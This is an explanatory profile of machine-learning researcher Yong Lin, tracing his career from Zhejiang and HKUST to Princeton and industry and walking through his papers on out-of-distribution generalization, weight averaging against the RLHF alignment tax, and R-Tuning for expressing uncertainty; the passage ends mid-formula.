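# Yong Lin: career and research, from HKUST to Princeton

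## Career, collaborators and honors

Yong Lin is a machine-learning researcher who took a PhD at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton University. He has worked, roughly in this order, on models that must handle data unlike their training data, the side effects of training language models to behave as people want, and ways of judging what a language model writes, either with a learned score or with a program that checks mathematical proofs. As of September 2026, his latest documented employer is Meta.

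### Basic concepts

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained model gives good results on examples that resemble the training data, but there is little assurance that it will do well on others. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Lin gives two cases on his homepage: a driving system trained on city roads and then used on country roads, and a diagnostic system trained on one hospital's patients and then used on another's. Performing well under such a shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization.

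Language models usually go through several rounds of training. In the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions, and needs far less data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning, is especially important to Lin's later work. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the picked answer the higher score. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lin has written about two problems with this method. First, adjusting the weights to win human approval can damage abilities the model already had. Second, the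 reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, so its scores may be misleading for other kinds of answers, which is another example of distribution shift.

### From Zhejiang to Princeton

Lin studied engineering at Zhejiang University in China. According to an older version of his homepage, he earned his bachelor's degree there in 2009–2013, ranking first among 207 students, and his master's in 2013–2016. He and Zheng Xu wrote a paper for *IEEE Transactions on Power Delivery* on reducing losses in the metal sheath of a power cable, where the current in the core induces further currents that waste energy as heat. It is the only paper on either version of his homepage that is not about machine learning.

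In 2017 Lin started working on machine learning at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Lin's older homepage lists the job as data scientist at Ant Financial, Alibaba's financial affiliate, while the newer one lists it as "Senior Machine Learning Engineer" at Alibaba. The older page gives the end date as 2022, while the newer one gives 2021 in the short biography and 2020 in the list of positions. The 2020 date fits best, because both pages say the PhD began that year and the biography places the Alibaba job before the PhD. Lin may have kept some tie to the company while studying, which would explain the later dates, but neither page mentions one.

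At HKUST, Lin joined the group of Tong Zhang, who specializes in machine learning theory. Lin's first paper on out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization appeared at a workshop in 2021. It was an empirical study of invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to keep models from relying on unstable cues. Lin also started a blog in Chinese about the method. Other papers from the PhD years deal with mislabeled training data and how to choose training examples.

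Lin defended the thesis, *Learning Under Distributional Shift*, on December 1, 2023. The committee consisted of Zhang, three other HKUST professors and Mingming Gong of the University of Melbourne, and another HKUST professor chaired it. In the thesis, Lin identified limits of invariant risk minimization and then argued that combinations of models can cope with unfamiliar data by using many different unstable cues. Lin was already working on fine-tuning language models by then, and the main papers on that subject came out at conferences in 2024. Lin also continued to study distributional shift, and a paper on how CLIP models, which link images to text, handle misleading cues appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year.

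Lin moved to Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) in August or September 2024; the homepage gives August in its news list and September in its list of positions. According to Princeton University's *Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI)*, the institute aims to improve fundamental understanding of AI, apply it across academic disciplines, and study its safety, policy and ethical implications. Lin led the institute's Goedel-Prover project, which trains language models to write proofs that a computer can check. In February 2025 he served as an area chair, a senior role in peer review, for ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by several language technology conferences.

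On November 7, 2025, Chi Jin, one of the Princeton professors Lin worked with, wrote on X that Lin was going to "Thinking Machine". He meant Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that says it wants to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable". A month earlier, Jin had reported early access to Tinker, the company's service for training models, and had used it to match one stage of the Princeton group's prover training with a cheaper method and a fifth of the data. Lin had left Princeton by March 2026, but his homepage still described him as a fellow there, and its last news item was from February 2025.

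Lin seems to have stayed there for less than a year. *Lab*, Danqi Chen's list of current and former members of the Princeton group, shows Lin as a PLI postdoc from 2024 to 2025, with Thinking Machines Lab as the first job afterwards and "Meta TBD" as the current one. "TBD" appears to be the name of a unit rather than a placeholder, since Chen lists "Meta TBD" for two other former members and just "Meta" for a third. TBD Lab is the group at Meta that develops the company's most advanced language models.

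That entry, from September 2026, is the only evidence for the move to Meta. In June 2026, ScaleML Lab, Zhang's group at the University of Illinois, still listed Lin as a research scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, as did Zhang in *Current Students*. Lin may have moved over the summer, or the Illinois lists may have been out of date. Chen, who reports in a short biography having spent the academic year 2025–26 at Thinking Machines Lab, is also well placed to know.

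Lin's publication record does not yet include work from either company. ML Anthology, a catalog of machine-learning publications, lists 18 papers on its *Lin, Yong* page. Four are dated 2026, and all four have Jin or Sanjeev Arora, another Princeton professor, as a co-author.

### Collaborators

Lin shares credit for most of this work. His homepage lists 20 papers, and on 15 of them an asterisk marks him as one of two or more equal contributors. He is the sole first author of only two, the cable paper and a 2022 paper on invariant features. The paper on the alignment tax (the loss of earlier abilities during alignment training) has 17 authors, four of them equal lead authors, and the second Goedel-Prover paper has 20.

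Tong Zhang is Lin's most frequent collaborator and co-wrote 14 of the 20 papers. They worked together on nearly all of both the OOD and the fine-tuning research, and continued to collaborate after both had left Hong Kong. Zhang has been a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since 2024 and previously worked at Rutgers University and at companies including IBM, Yahoo, Baidu and Tencent.

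Hanze Dong was also a student in Zhang's group, though he was in mathematics and Lin was in computer science. They defended their theses a day apart. Dong and Lin shared equal first authorship of the 2022 paper *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, an attempt to make that training method less prone to overfitting. Dong's publication list has three more papers with Lin: one on approximating probability distributions, one on the benefits of diverse unstable cues, and the one on the alignment tax. Dong has since moved from Salesforce's research arm to Microsoft, where he is a senior researcher.

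Han Zhao began working with Lin when Lin's research turned to language models. Zhao co-authored the alignment-tax paper and a 2024 paper on a method that lets users set the balance between competing preferences, such as helpfulness and brevity. Their 2025 paper combines several fine-tuned models by merging small parts of their weights. Zhao has been at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since 2021, and Zhang's move there in 2024 put Lin's two senior collaborators on this work in the same department. Zhao's university profile lists Zhao as an assistant professor and an Amazon Scholar.

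At Princeton the company changed. Jin, Arora and Chen all signed both Goedel-Prover papers, and outside that project each had a different share in Lin's work:

- Chi Jin worked with Lin on a study of whether it helps to combine the answers of different language models. Jin is an associate professor at Princeton and since January 2026 has been on leave at OpenAI.
- Sanjeev Arora is a co-author of a paper on why language models make poor reward models, of another on choosing training examples by the skills a model lacks, and, with Jin, of a test of provers on inequalities.
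- Danqi Chen has no other joint paper with Lin on the homepage or in the ML Anthology catalog, but Mengzhou Xia, then Chen's doctoral student, worked on the first Goedel-Prover paper and on the study of combined answers. Chen remains an associate professor at Princeton and an associate director of PLI.

### Honors

Lin received the Hong Kong PhD Fellowship in 2020. Hong Kong's Research Grants Council awards it to incoming doctoral students, so it reflects his record before HKUST. At Zhejiang, he had won China's National Scholarship in 2010, 2011 and 2015, and the title of Outstanding Graduate of Zhejiang Province in 2013.

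Lin received the Apple Scholars in AI/ML fellowship in March 2023, according to HKUST's *2023 Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD fellowship*. The fellowship pays for doctoral study and provides a mentor at Apple and the chance of an internship. Apple named 22 scholars that year, and Lin, in the algorithms and architectures category, was the only one from Hong Kong. Only universities that Apple invites can take part.

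In June 2024, *R-Tuning*, a paper on teaching language models to decline questions they cannot answer, won an Outstanding Paper Award from the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). Lin was one of three equal lead authors, along with Hanning Zhang, who is listed first, and Shizhe Diao. According to Hanning Zhang, six of 2,434 papers received the award. The award notice on the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Tong Zhang* page credits only the co-authors at Illinois and omits all three lead authors.

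Conferences also singled out several of Lin's papers. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* earned a full talk at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2022. Three others received spotlights, a smaller distinction, at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023 and at ICLR in 2023. Lin's work also ranked first on two public leaderboards, for combined answers in October 2024 and for theorem proving in February 2025, though such rankings change within months.

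### Public statements

Lin has said little in public about the purpose of the research. The fullest remarks appear in HKUST's announcement of the Apple award, *PhD Student LIN Yong Received Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship*. In it, Lin promised to look for "more robust and adaptable models" to meet the challenges of very large machine-learning systems, and credited Zhang with encouraging research that is "foundational, practical and impactful". Such statements are common in award announcements, but Lin's stated aim matches the papers of the next year, which extended questions about robustness from image classifiers to large language models.

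Lin writes on his homepage that at Alibaba he saw both what machine learning could do and the "inherent challenges and instability of deep models in industrial settings". He doesn't name a product or describe a failure, so it is unclear whether the problems came from changing data, training that gave different results each time, or something else. The remark gives a practical motive for his doctorate on distribution shift, though he wrote it years afterwards, when the direction of his research was already clear.

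Neither homepage nor the HKUST announcement covers broader AI risk, including catastrophic risk, regulation and how AI companies should govern themselves. The closest they come is Lin's definition of alignment as getting language models to put helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty first. He lists alignment under "trustworthiness", along with OOD generalization and machine-checked proofs. In this usage, a trustworthy model stays accurate on unfamiliar data, flags uncertain answers, and produces work that a program can verify.

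## Doctoral research on models for unfamiliar data

In the thesis, Lin first tried to fix invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that trains a model to rely only on invariant features. These are properties of the input whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across settings. The model should ignore spurious features, which predict the answer in the training data but may not elsewhere.

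### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, known as IRM, with the example of a program that tells cows from camels. Most photos show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a model can do well in training by recognizing the landscape, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Ordinary training minimizes only the average error, so it doesn't favor the animal's shape over the landscape. Data often come from several settings, such as different countries, and IRM uses the differences between them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is unstable and the model should not rely on it.

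The standard test for such methods is Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The figures here come from *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related training method. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape can be right only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Green digits have a 90% chance of being labeled 5–9 in one training setting and 80% in the other, so color is the better cue in training. In the test the chance is 10%, so a model that relies on color does far worse than guessing.

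IRM adds a penalty to ordinary training. In the usual version, IRMv1, the training program minimizes this sum over the training settings e:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ]

Φ is the model and Rₑ is its loss, a measure of error, in setting e. The number w multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which the loss would change if w moved slightly away from 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model relies on color, the right level of confidence is higher in the 90% setting than in the 80% setting, so no single scaling of the output suits both. In at least one setting, a different w would lower the loss, so the gradient isn't zero and the penalty applies. Shape is equally reliable in both settings, so if the model relies on shape instead, w = 1 can be the best choice in each and the penalty is then zero.

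### How overfitting defeats the penalty

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM turns into ordinary training when a network is large enough to memorize its training data. If a model fits every training example perfectly, including the mislabeled ones, its loss is zero in every setting. The loss can't go any lower, so its gradient is also zero, and so is the IRM penalty. Every such model is therefore an optimal solution of the IRM problem, whether it uses shape, color or a memory of individual images.

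The team trained small networks normally on Colored MNIST, tracking the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use color, then fell to zero as they memorized the data. At that point, changing the color could still change the prediction for 60–70% of the test images. The penalty reached zero sooner with larger networks and with fewer training examples.

Lin had encountered the problem a year earlier. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models*, Lin, Lian and Zhang (2021) joined photos to handwritten digits. The photo determined the label, apart from 10% noise. The digit matched the label for 99.9% of images in one training setting, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy with the 18-layer ResNet-18, but only 43.3% with the 50-layer ResNet-50, with large variation between runs. Ordinary training of the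 larger network gave 38.1%.

However, one form of InvRat, a variant of IRM, improved from 75.8% to 81.2% on the larger network. The later proof shows that bad solutions exist for large networks, even with InvRat, but not that training will always reach one.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* also offers a remedy. It treats a model as two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier that turns the features into an answer. For each setting, it estimates a probability distribution over classifiers that fit the data, which is harder to overfit than the single best classifier IRM looks for. If the features are invariant, these distributions nearly coincide, and one shared distribution works about as well in every setting as that setting's own. If the features are spurious, the settings' own distributions do better, and the method uses the size of that advantage as the penalty.

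On Colored MNIST, the Bayesian method's advantage over IRMv1 was much larger when training data was scarce. With the full 50,000 training images, it scored 70.0% against 67.5% for IRMv1. With 5,000 images, it scored 60.0% against 26.2%, while a network trained without the misleading color scored 64.2%. Simpler defenses against overfitting, such as stopping the training early, helped IRMv1 but left it more than 15 points behind. The results were less impressive on photos joined to digits, where the Bayesian method scored 59.3%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier method and 83.7% for a network trained without the misleading digits. It closed less than a quarter of the gap between those two.

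In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried limiting how many features the model can use. A linear model with more features than training examples can always reach zero loss, and a cap on the number of features prevents this. They argued that if the cap equals the number of invariant features, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unwanted features. But developers seldom know how many features are invariant. The proof may also have been faulty, since Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, describe their own analysis of the method as "the first correct" one of its type, though they too see promise in sparsity.

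### When the settings are unknown

All of these methods need to know which setting each training example came from. Often a developer has only one pooled dataset, and several research groups had proposed ways to infer the settings from it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example involves two imaginary worlds, each with two equally large settings. The percentages show how often each cue matches the label:

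| Cue | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% in both settings | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Color | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both settings |
| Invariant feature | Shape | Color |

Once the settings are pooled, the two worlds produce identical proportions. Shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%. Both cues match in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only color in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm can determine from these proportions which world the data came from, so any rule for picking the invariant feature must fail in one of them. The paper extends this argument to data in general.

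An experiment supported this. EIIL, a method that infers the settings, scored 67.2% on the usual Colored MNIST test but 17.8% on a version with the roles of shape and color swapped. IRM with the true settings scored 66.4% on the usual test and 84.7% on the swapped version.

The way out is extra information about each example, such as its date or location. ZIN, the method in the paper, learns to sort the examples into groups by this information so as to make the IRM penalty as large as possible, while the model learns to keep the penalty small. The information must meet two conditions:

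- It must add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. Formally, H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, Xᵥ stands for the invariant features, and ρ(Z) is any grouping based on the extra information Z. Otherwise the method may throw out good features.
- For every spurious feature, it must allow some grouping in which that feature's relation to the label differs between groups. Otherwise the spurious feature looks stable and the model keeps it.

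In tests on real data, ZIN's accuracy depended on the additional information it was given. One task was to judge whether a person in a photo was smiling, with gender as a spurious feature. In the worst test setting, ordinary training scored 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one extra annotation, but reached 67.3% with seven, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. IRM, which was given gender labels, scored 75.0%. In another task, classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Climate itself helps predict what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition.

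That condition is hard to check in practice because you would need to know the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. The developer has to bring in outside knowledge about what causes what. The guarantees also cover only fairly simple feature extractors, not deep networks. Newer work still needs known settings. For example, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, calculate the probability that each feature is invariant, but start from data already divided by setting.

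### Why combined models do well

By the end of his doctorate, Lin thought IRM performed inadequately on large real-world datasets. Combined models were doing very well on such datasets, which was puzzling because IRM theory suggests that models with spurious features should fail.

Models can be combined by running each one and adding their output scores, or by model averaging, which averages the weights of models with the same architecture. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than either original. The two methods can give different results because the layers of a network multiply one another. In a simplified two-layer analysis, a feature that both models have learned counts twice as much as a feature that only one has learned when the outputs are added, and four times as much when the weights are averaged, because it doubles in each layer. This extra emphasis on shared features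 can help if they are mostly invariant. Lin later used averaging to limit the side effects of alignment training.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both originals got wrong. The paper explains this with the example of a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background, and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because cows usually stand on grass. The other uses shape and fur, and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because camels are usually brown. Both models are wrong, but they favor different wrong animals, so averaging lowers the cow and camel scores to 0.3 each and leaves dog highest at 0.4.

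A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows when this works. Suppose three cues each give a yes-or-no answer, their errors are independent, and each is wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote is wrong if exactly two cues are wrong (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8%) or all three are (0.4³ = 6.4%), so it is wrong 35.2% of the time, less often than any single cue. If each cue is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time, more often than any single cue.

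The paper's theory assumes that on unfamiliar data a spurious feature either still holds or, with probability p, takes a value typical of a randomly chosen class. Wrong answers are therefore scattered across classes, and the right class always keeps an advantage. The theory doesn't cover cases like Colored MNIST, where color is systematically reversed in the test data and more cues like it would only make a vote less accurate.

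To test the theory, the team built MultiColorMNIST, in which each image has 32 colored patches that all match the digit in training. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and added their outputs. At p = 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% together. At p = 0.9, they scored 26.0% and 26.6% separately and 29.3% together, a smaller gain. Combining the networks helped little when there was only one colored cue, because both had learned the same thing.

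The paper's title suggests that spurious features are good for a model, but its own formula is more qualified. For a model with nᵥ invariant and nₛ spurious features, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with

t = (1 − p)√nₛ + nᵥ/√nₛ

Combining two equally good models that share no features doubles the number of invariant and spurious features and multiplies t by √2. Adding only spurious features lowers t until nₛ reaches nᵥ/(1 − p), which is 50 when there are five invariant features and p = 0.9. So combining models helps because each one also adds invariant features. A model with no spurious features would still be best if it were possible to train one.

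The team also found a flaw in WiSE-FT. Fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident, so the fine-tuned model dominates the average. On one set of difficult photos, its accuracy was 37% while its average confidence was above 70%. Their fix, BANG, fine-tunes the model with softened labels and blends of two images (Mixup) before averaging. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and five variants, such as sketches of the same objects.

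| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with Mixup, no averaging | 83.0 | 56.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Averaging clearly works here. Scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model before averaging did nearly as well as BANG, which supports the point about overconfidence. The evidence that diverse spurious features are responsible is weaker, because nobody can count such features in real photos. It is mostly heat maps showing the two original models relying on different parts of an image.

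### Familiar against unfamiliar data

The table also shows that the model with the highest ImageNet score, fine-tuned with Mixup, is eight points behind BANG on the variants, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would pick the wrong model. Teney, Oh, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can move in opposite directions. This contradicted several large studies in which the two had usually risen together.

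Their main case was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the data, and also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Beyond a certain point, models that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the unfamiliar one. Four of five other datasets showed the pattern to some extent. The pattern disappeared when the team kept only models trained for the full ten passes and plotted them together, which may be why others had missed it. They say they can't estimate how common it is, and advise developers to track accuracy on more than one kind of data.

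They also proved, for a simple linear model, that one more spurious feature can reduce the error on familiar data and increase it on unfamiliar data. This fits the formula above, where spurious features added on their own do harm at first, though it seems to clash with the work on diversification.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The ImageNet variants may overstate CLIP's robustness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that such test sets target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP learned from a much larger collection of images and captions with its own biases. BANG's gains on the variants therefore don't show that averaging fixes CLIP's reliance on spurious features.

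They built a test set for those, called CounterAnimal, from wildlife photos on iNaturalist. They sorted the photos by background, ran one CLIP model on them, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photos with the background where the model did best went into the "easy" group, and photos with the background where it did worst went into the "hard" group. The test set has 45 kinds of animal and 13,100 photos. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and its overall accuracy was 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group.

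All the other CLIP models in the main comparison also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models and more carefully filtered training data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not reliably help. Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models, but the comparison favors them because the team chose photos that had misled a CLIP model. The results are good evidence that CLIP models share spurious features of their own, but weak evidence that ImageNet models are more robust in general.

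A later paper, *From What to How* (2025), reports that CLIP models withstand spurious features better than simple linear classifiers do, and that larger ones do best, but that they cope much worse with ambiguous words (such as "crane", the bird or the machine) and with text inside images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) questions CounterAnimal's method. It argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model was relying on the background, because an unusual scene can be harder for other reasons, and that a high score doesn't prove the model was using the animal. It measures which parts of an image affect the answer, and compares 18 CLIP models on a new dataset of controlled variations. Researchers still use CounterAnimal, for instance in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) and in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust how models represent images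 internally.

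## The side effects of fine-tuning language models

After RLHF, a language model may give answers that people prefer but translate worse than before. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss, called the alignment tax, and compared ways to reduce it. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best and was one of the simplest methods. WiSE-FT averages CLIP's weights in a similar way.

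The first version of the paper, from September 2023, was a technical report on forgetting during fine-tuning in general, rather than on RLHF. It included tests on CLIP and on Galactica, a language model for science. Training Galactica on one set of medical questions improved its results on two other medical sets but worsened its results on common-sense questions and, most of all, its ability to follow instructions. Averaging recovered part of the lost performance with little change on the medical questions. The final version, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2024, applied averaging to alignment.

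### Measuring the alignment tax

The team used OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, because its original training data is public. They first fine-tuned it on chatbot conversations, then applied RLHF with data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each prompt.

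Over ten rounds the reward went up, while reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The team then tried these remedies:

- Early stopping ends RLHF after fewer rounds.
- Weight penalties keep the weights close to their starting values.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.
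- Knowledge distillation penalizes outputs that differ from those of the starting model.
- Experience replay mixes some of the original training data into RLHF.
- Model averaging leaves RLHF alone and blends the weights afterwards.

The remedies generally reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward. The team ran each remedy at several strengths and plotted reward against ability, judging a remedy better if it preserved more ability at the same reward. Averaging beat nearly all the others, and experience replay beat it only on reading comprehension.

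The result for replay is surprising because replay used extra data, up to four times as much as RLHF itself. The team's explanation is that this was still a tiny part of the original 1.2 trillion tokens (word pieces), so it contained few examples of many abilities. They put the share at 0.03%, but four times the 400 million tokens of RLHF data is about 0.13%, which is still small enough for the explanation to hold.

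Averaging also did better than the usual safeguard in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm. That safeguard lowers the reward when the model's outputs drift too far from those of the starting model. This comparison is less reliable because PPO was unstable. In some runs the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence, and the team kept the best of three runs.

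### How averaging works

If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose RLHF changed one weight from 0.50 to 0.90. With α = 0.25, the averaged weight is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60. The same calculation applies to every averaged weight, and it involves no training, so a developer can try many values of α cheaply.

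The paper reports that α = 0.2 reduced the tax without loss of reward. By the formula, that setting would undo four fifths of RLHF's change to the weights, so the result is hard to believe. Perhaps α was the share of the pre-RLHF weights in those experiments, and averaging undid only a fifth of the change. The definition of α is worth checking before reusing the published settings.

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues extended the theory of diverse features from Lin's work on image classifiers. They imagine two models trained for two tasks. Each uses n features, nₒ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If the tasks have the same set of possible answers, a single model's accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n and the averaged model's accuracy rises with

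√2(1 − p)n / √(n + nₒ)

With n = 16 and p = 0.5, the single model's value is 2. The averaged model's value is 2.83 if the two models share no features, 2.31 if they share eight, and still 2 if they share all 16. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks have no answers in common. So it should help most where the tasks are similar but the models have learned different things about them.

The theory describes simple classifiers, not models that write text, so the team looked for signs of the same effect in OpenLLaMA-3B. The lower layers of a language model handle basics such as word meanings, which are useful both for translating and for writing answers people like. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, as the theory predicts. Averaging other layers gave different trade-offs.

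### A different ratio for each group of layers

This led to Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), called Adaptive Model Averaging in an earlier version. HMA divides the network into several groups of layers, typically three, and gives each its own averaging ratio, α. To set the ratios, the team had the RLHF model answer prompts from its training and collected about 2,000 high-scoring answers. They then searched for the ratios that made the averaged model most likely to give those answers. The ratios must add up to a fixed total, because otherwise the search would tend to return the RLHF model itself, with no averaging.

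The search uses only RLHF data, which is an advantage because developers can't collect examples of every ability they want to keep. AdaMerging, an earlier method that also sets ratios layer by layer, needs examples from the tasks it is meant to preserve. When the team gave it reading-comprehension data, the merged model did poorly on common-sense questions.

HMA gave a better trade-off than ordinary averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B. This held for rejection sampling, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The team also confirmed the benefit on Mistral-7B. Much of the gain may be possible without the search, since some hand-set ratios that differed by only 0.1 between groups beat equal ratios on all three kinds of task.

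These experiments are good evidence that averaging reduces forgetting in small models. They provide little evidence about the size of the tax in today's much larger models, or about abilities such as programming and long conversations, which the team didn't test. The measure of alignment is also narrow. On OpenLLaMA-3B, it was a reward model's score for answers of at most 196 tokens, and rejection sampling trains the model to raise that kind of score. Averaging could make a model somewhat less helpful without the score reflecting it. Lin's group later used averaging for a different purpose in Goedel-Prover-V2, to keep the prover's attempts varied.

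### Teaching models to express doubt

Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to make things up. Models learn most of their facts in the first round of training, and developers then fine-tune them on questions with correct answers, including questions about facts the model never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches the model to guess, because every example has an answer and none has an "I don't know". Their method, which won the NAACL award, adds the missing examples in two steps:

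1. The original model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
2. The team adds a follow-up to each example, asking whether the model is sure of its answer. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. They then fine-tune the model on all the examples, with the correct answers left in.

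Zhang, Diao, Lin and their co-authors mainly judged the method by average precision, which measures whether a model is more confident when it is right. A model that answers two of four questions correctly scores 100% if it is most confident about those two answers, and about 42% if it is least confident about them. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each cell gives R-Tuning's score first.

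| Test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, topics seen in training | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new topics | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but nearly all the large gains were on the largest model. OpenLLaMA-3B did no better than chance on MMLU, so its "certain" set there was mostly lucky guesses, and it had little to learn from the labels.

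R-Tuned models declined to answer 87–99% of unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented animal lives or why mice can catch cats. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1–35%, even though their instructions said they could refuse.

The same experiment gives mixed support to the team's account of why models guess. OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-13B refused less often after ordinary fine-tuning. On one of the three sets of unanswerable questions, LLaMA-13B's refusal rate fell from 24% to 6%. LLaMA-7B, however, refused more often on all three sets. R-Tuning clearly works on such questions, but fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can't fully explain the guessing.

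Training a model to refuse questions it is unsure about can also reduce the number it gets right. In one variant of R-Tuning, the team replaced the answers in the uncertain set with refusals. On familiar ParaRel topics, LLaMA-13B then answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right. Out of 100 questions, the cautious model therefore gave about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, compared with 67 right and 33 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The cautious model may be preferable in medicine, but it would do much worse in a quiz. The main version of R-Tuning avoids some of this loss by giving an answer along with any doubt about it, so the user can decide whether to rely on it.

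In another variant, the team asked the model each training question ten times and labeled the half with the most varied answers as uncertain, without checking them against the correct answers. This variant did better than the main version in eight of twelve comparisons. In all twelve, it also beat an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence the team measured by asking it each test question ten times. The team had expected the reverse, since measuring doubt on the actual question should be more accurate than learning it from other questions. They speculate that learning to express doubt also improves how the model represents easy questions internally.

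R-Tuning gives only two levels of confidence, which is crude, but other researchers have used it. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of models that look up documents before answering, uses it as one of two standard ways to teach refusal and cites its "broad adoption".

### Letting users choose the balance

RLHF normally gives each answer a single score, so it trains a model for an average user. But people disagree, for example about length. Raters often give longer answers higher marks for helpfulness, so RLHF tends to make models wordy, which suits some users and annoys others. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, proposed Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), in which the user sets the balance with two numbers. The total reward is

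R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

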